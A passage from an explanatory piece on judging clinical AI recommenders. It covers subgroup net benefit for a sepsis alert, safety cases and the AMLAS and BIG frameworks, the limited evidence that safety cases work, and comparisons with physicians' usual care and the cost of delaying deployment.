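| True positives | 74 | 6 |
| False positives | 30 | 60 |
| Net benefit at *t* = 10% | 0.088 | −0.003 |

The smaller group would be slightly better off if no one were treated. The overall figure is still correct because the larger group gains much more than the smaller group loses. Calculating net benefit for each group would reveal the smaller group's loss if the records identified the groups and the labels were equally accurate in both.

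Gains and risks also extend beyond patients and fall on different people. A hospital may save money on staff, and the manufacturer earns a fee, while patients suffer the consequences of a missed diagnosis. Wu and colleagues point out that developers expect physicians to review every piece of advice and take responsibility for it. A physician without time to do that takes the blame for mistakes that the manufacturer could have prevented more easily.

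*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the people affected, or their representatives, should openly discuss trade-offs between benefit and risk and accept or reject them. This would prevent the manufacturer from settling the question alone by choosing a threshold. The choice would still be difficult, since patients who want faster diagnosis and patients who fear unnecessary treatment may both have good reasons.

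### How a safety case joins the evidence

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for its stated use. Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, after the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. The offshore oil industry adopted them after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the railways adopted them after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham rail crash. Habli and colleagues explain that regulators were moving away from detailed rules, which soon become outdated in a changing industry. Instead, the regulator sets the goal, and the operator has to show how it will meet it.

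The author of a safety case starts with one main claim and divides it into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them directly. For a sepsis alert on the general wards of one hospital, part of the argument might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The test labels are accurate enough | Specialists recheck a random sample of charts | Many patients had sepsis that nobody treated or recorded |
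| The alert finds sepsis before staff do | A trial run with hidden alerts, scored up to the first antibiotic order | Most correct alerts come after the order |
| Staff respond well | Response times and observation on the wards | Nurses check patients less often when there is no alert |
| The hospital will notice a decline | Daily counts of alerts and missing values, with monthly expert review | Nobody has the authority to switch the alert off |
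| Patients benefit | A comparison of deaths on wards with and without the alert | Deaths are no lower, or other patients receive worse care |

A manufacturer with an excellent AUROC has evidence for part of the second row and little for the rest of the table.

Researchers at the University of York developed a method called AMLAS for the part of the safety case that concerns the model itself. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages. Developers define the model's role and setting, turn the hazards of the whole system into requirements for the model, and show that the data suit those requirements. They then justify how they trained the model, test it on new cases, and check that it still meets the requirements once it is integrated into the system. Each stage has a template for its part of the argument.

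The stages form a loop, so if tests show that the alert often misses sepsis in patients with kidney disease, the developers may have to write a new requirement and collect more data on these patients before retraining the model. Paterson and colleagues stress that a safety claim, unlike a performance claim, is meaningless without reference to the system, its surroundings and its hazards. In the York study of sudden changes in vasopressor dose, researchers applied the same reasoning by turning a clinical danger into a penalty during training.

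The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument places AMLAS, which covers models built for a single purpose, within a larger safety case. One part of the argument concerns ethics, including who accepts which trade-offs, and another concerns the whole system, including staff and monitoring. A further part covers general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, which are not designed for any particular clinic. A hospital that builds a recommender on such a model would need evidence about the model's general faults and its use on that hospital's patients.

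### Do safety cases work?

There is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues, who advocate them, acknowledge that industries have adopted them because they seem sensible, not because anyone has proved their value. They also accept that a safety case can become a bureaucratic exercise, as a review found after the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006.

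The York group replies that the greatest strength of a safety case is the habits behind it, not the document. People who have to argue that a system is safe must keep looking for hazards, state their assumptions and let others challenge them. This is plausible but does not fully answer the criticism, because habits of mind are harder to measure than documents, and nobody has shown that writing safety cases produces them. The group also designed AMLAS and the BIG argument, so its own worked examples are weak evidence that the methods would help a typical manufacturer.

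The manufacturer also has a conflict of interest, because it usually writes the case and wants it to succeed. This encourages it to look for supporting evidence. An independent reviewer whose task is to refute the claims would reduce this problem.

A more modest defence of safety cases is that a hospital already has to decide whether a label audit, a test score, a monitoring plan and a trial together justify using a recommender. Writing down the reasoning takes time, but it lets someone else find a missing step. If an alert later harms patients, investigators can also see which assumption failed. These advantages depend on someone reading the case critically, but not on proof that safety cases reduce accidents across a whole industry.

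### Compared with what?

Gathering all this evidence takes time, and patients fall ill in the meantime. Doctors make mistakes too. Research shows that they both overtest and undertest for heart attack. Wu and colleagues argue that anyone worried about harm from AI advice should compare it with the harm from the alternatives. Every language model they evaluated had less potential for severe harm than doing nothing.

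These patients already receive some care, however. Their own doctor makes a plan, and a specialist may later improve it. A randomized study by Wu and colleagues comes closer to this situation. They asked 101 American generalist physicians to write plans for six cases each, two using conventional resources such as web searches and reference works, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. Plans scored higher when the physicians could use AI. But the physicians often left out appropriate suggestions that GPT-5.4 had made, and even with its help they scored lower than leading models working alone.

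This is good evidence that AI can improve a written plan, but weaker evidence that patients would do better. In the Kenyan trial, better recorded plans did not clearly reduce treatment failure. The scoring may also favour software, because language models suggested the possible actions that the experts rated, and physicians may not write down routine advice that a model spells out. The comparison is also changing. Wu and colleagues report that 66% of American physicians already use language models, so a new recommender may have to outperform doctors who consult a chatbot.

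The argument that delay harms patients holds if the software works. Suppose 100 sepsis patients die in a hospital each year and an alert would save ten of them. Waiting two years for a trial would result in 20 preventable deaths. But if the alert distracted staff and caused ten extra deaths a year, using it for those two years would kill 20 patients. Before the trial, nobody knows whether the alert would prevent deaths or cause them. The errors of present care are a reason to test the alert quickly, but they are not evidence that it will help.

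A hospital can also reduce the harm from waiting by giving the alert to a randomly chosen half of its wards. Patients in those wards get any benefit at once, and patients in the other wards are protected from any harm the alert does. The case for caution is stronger when the same software will run in hundreds of hospitals, because a fault in it can affect patients in all of them on the same day, whereas one doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients.

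The right comparison also depends on the setting. In a rural clinic where patients wait months for a specialist, the alternative to the software is a generalist working alone. A recommender that occasionally makes serious mistakes might be worth using there if its limits are clearly stated, but might not be in a teaching hospital where a specialist can answer the same question within an hour.
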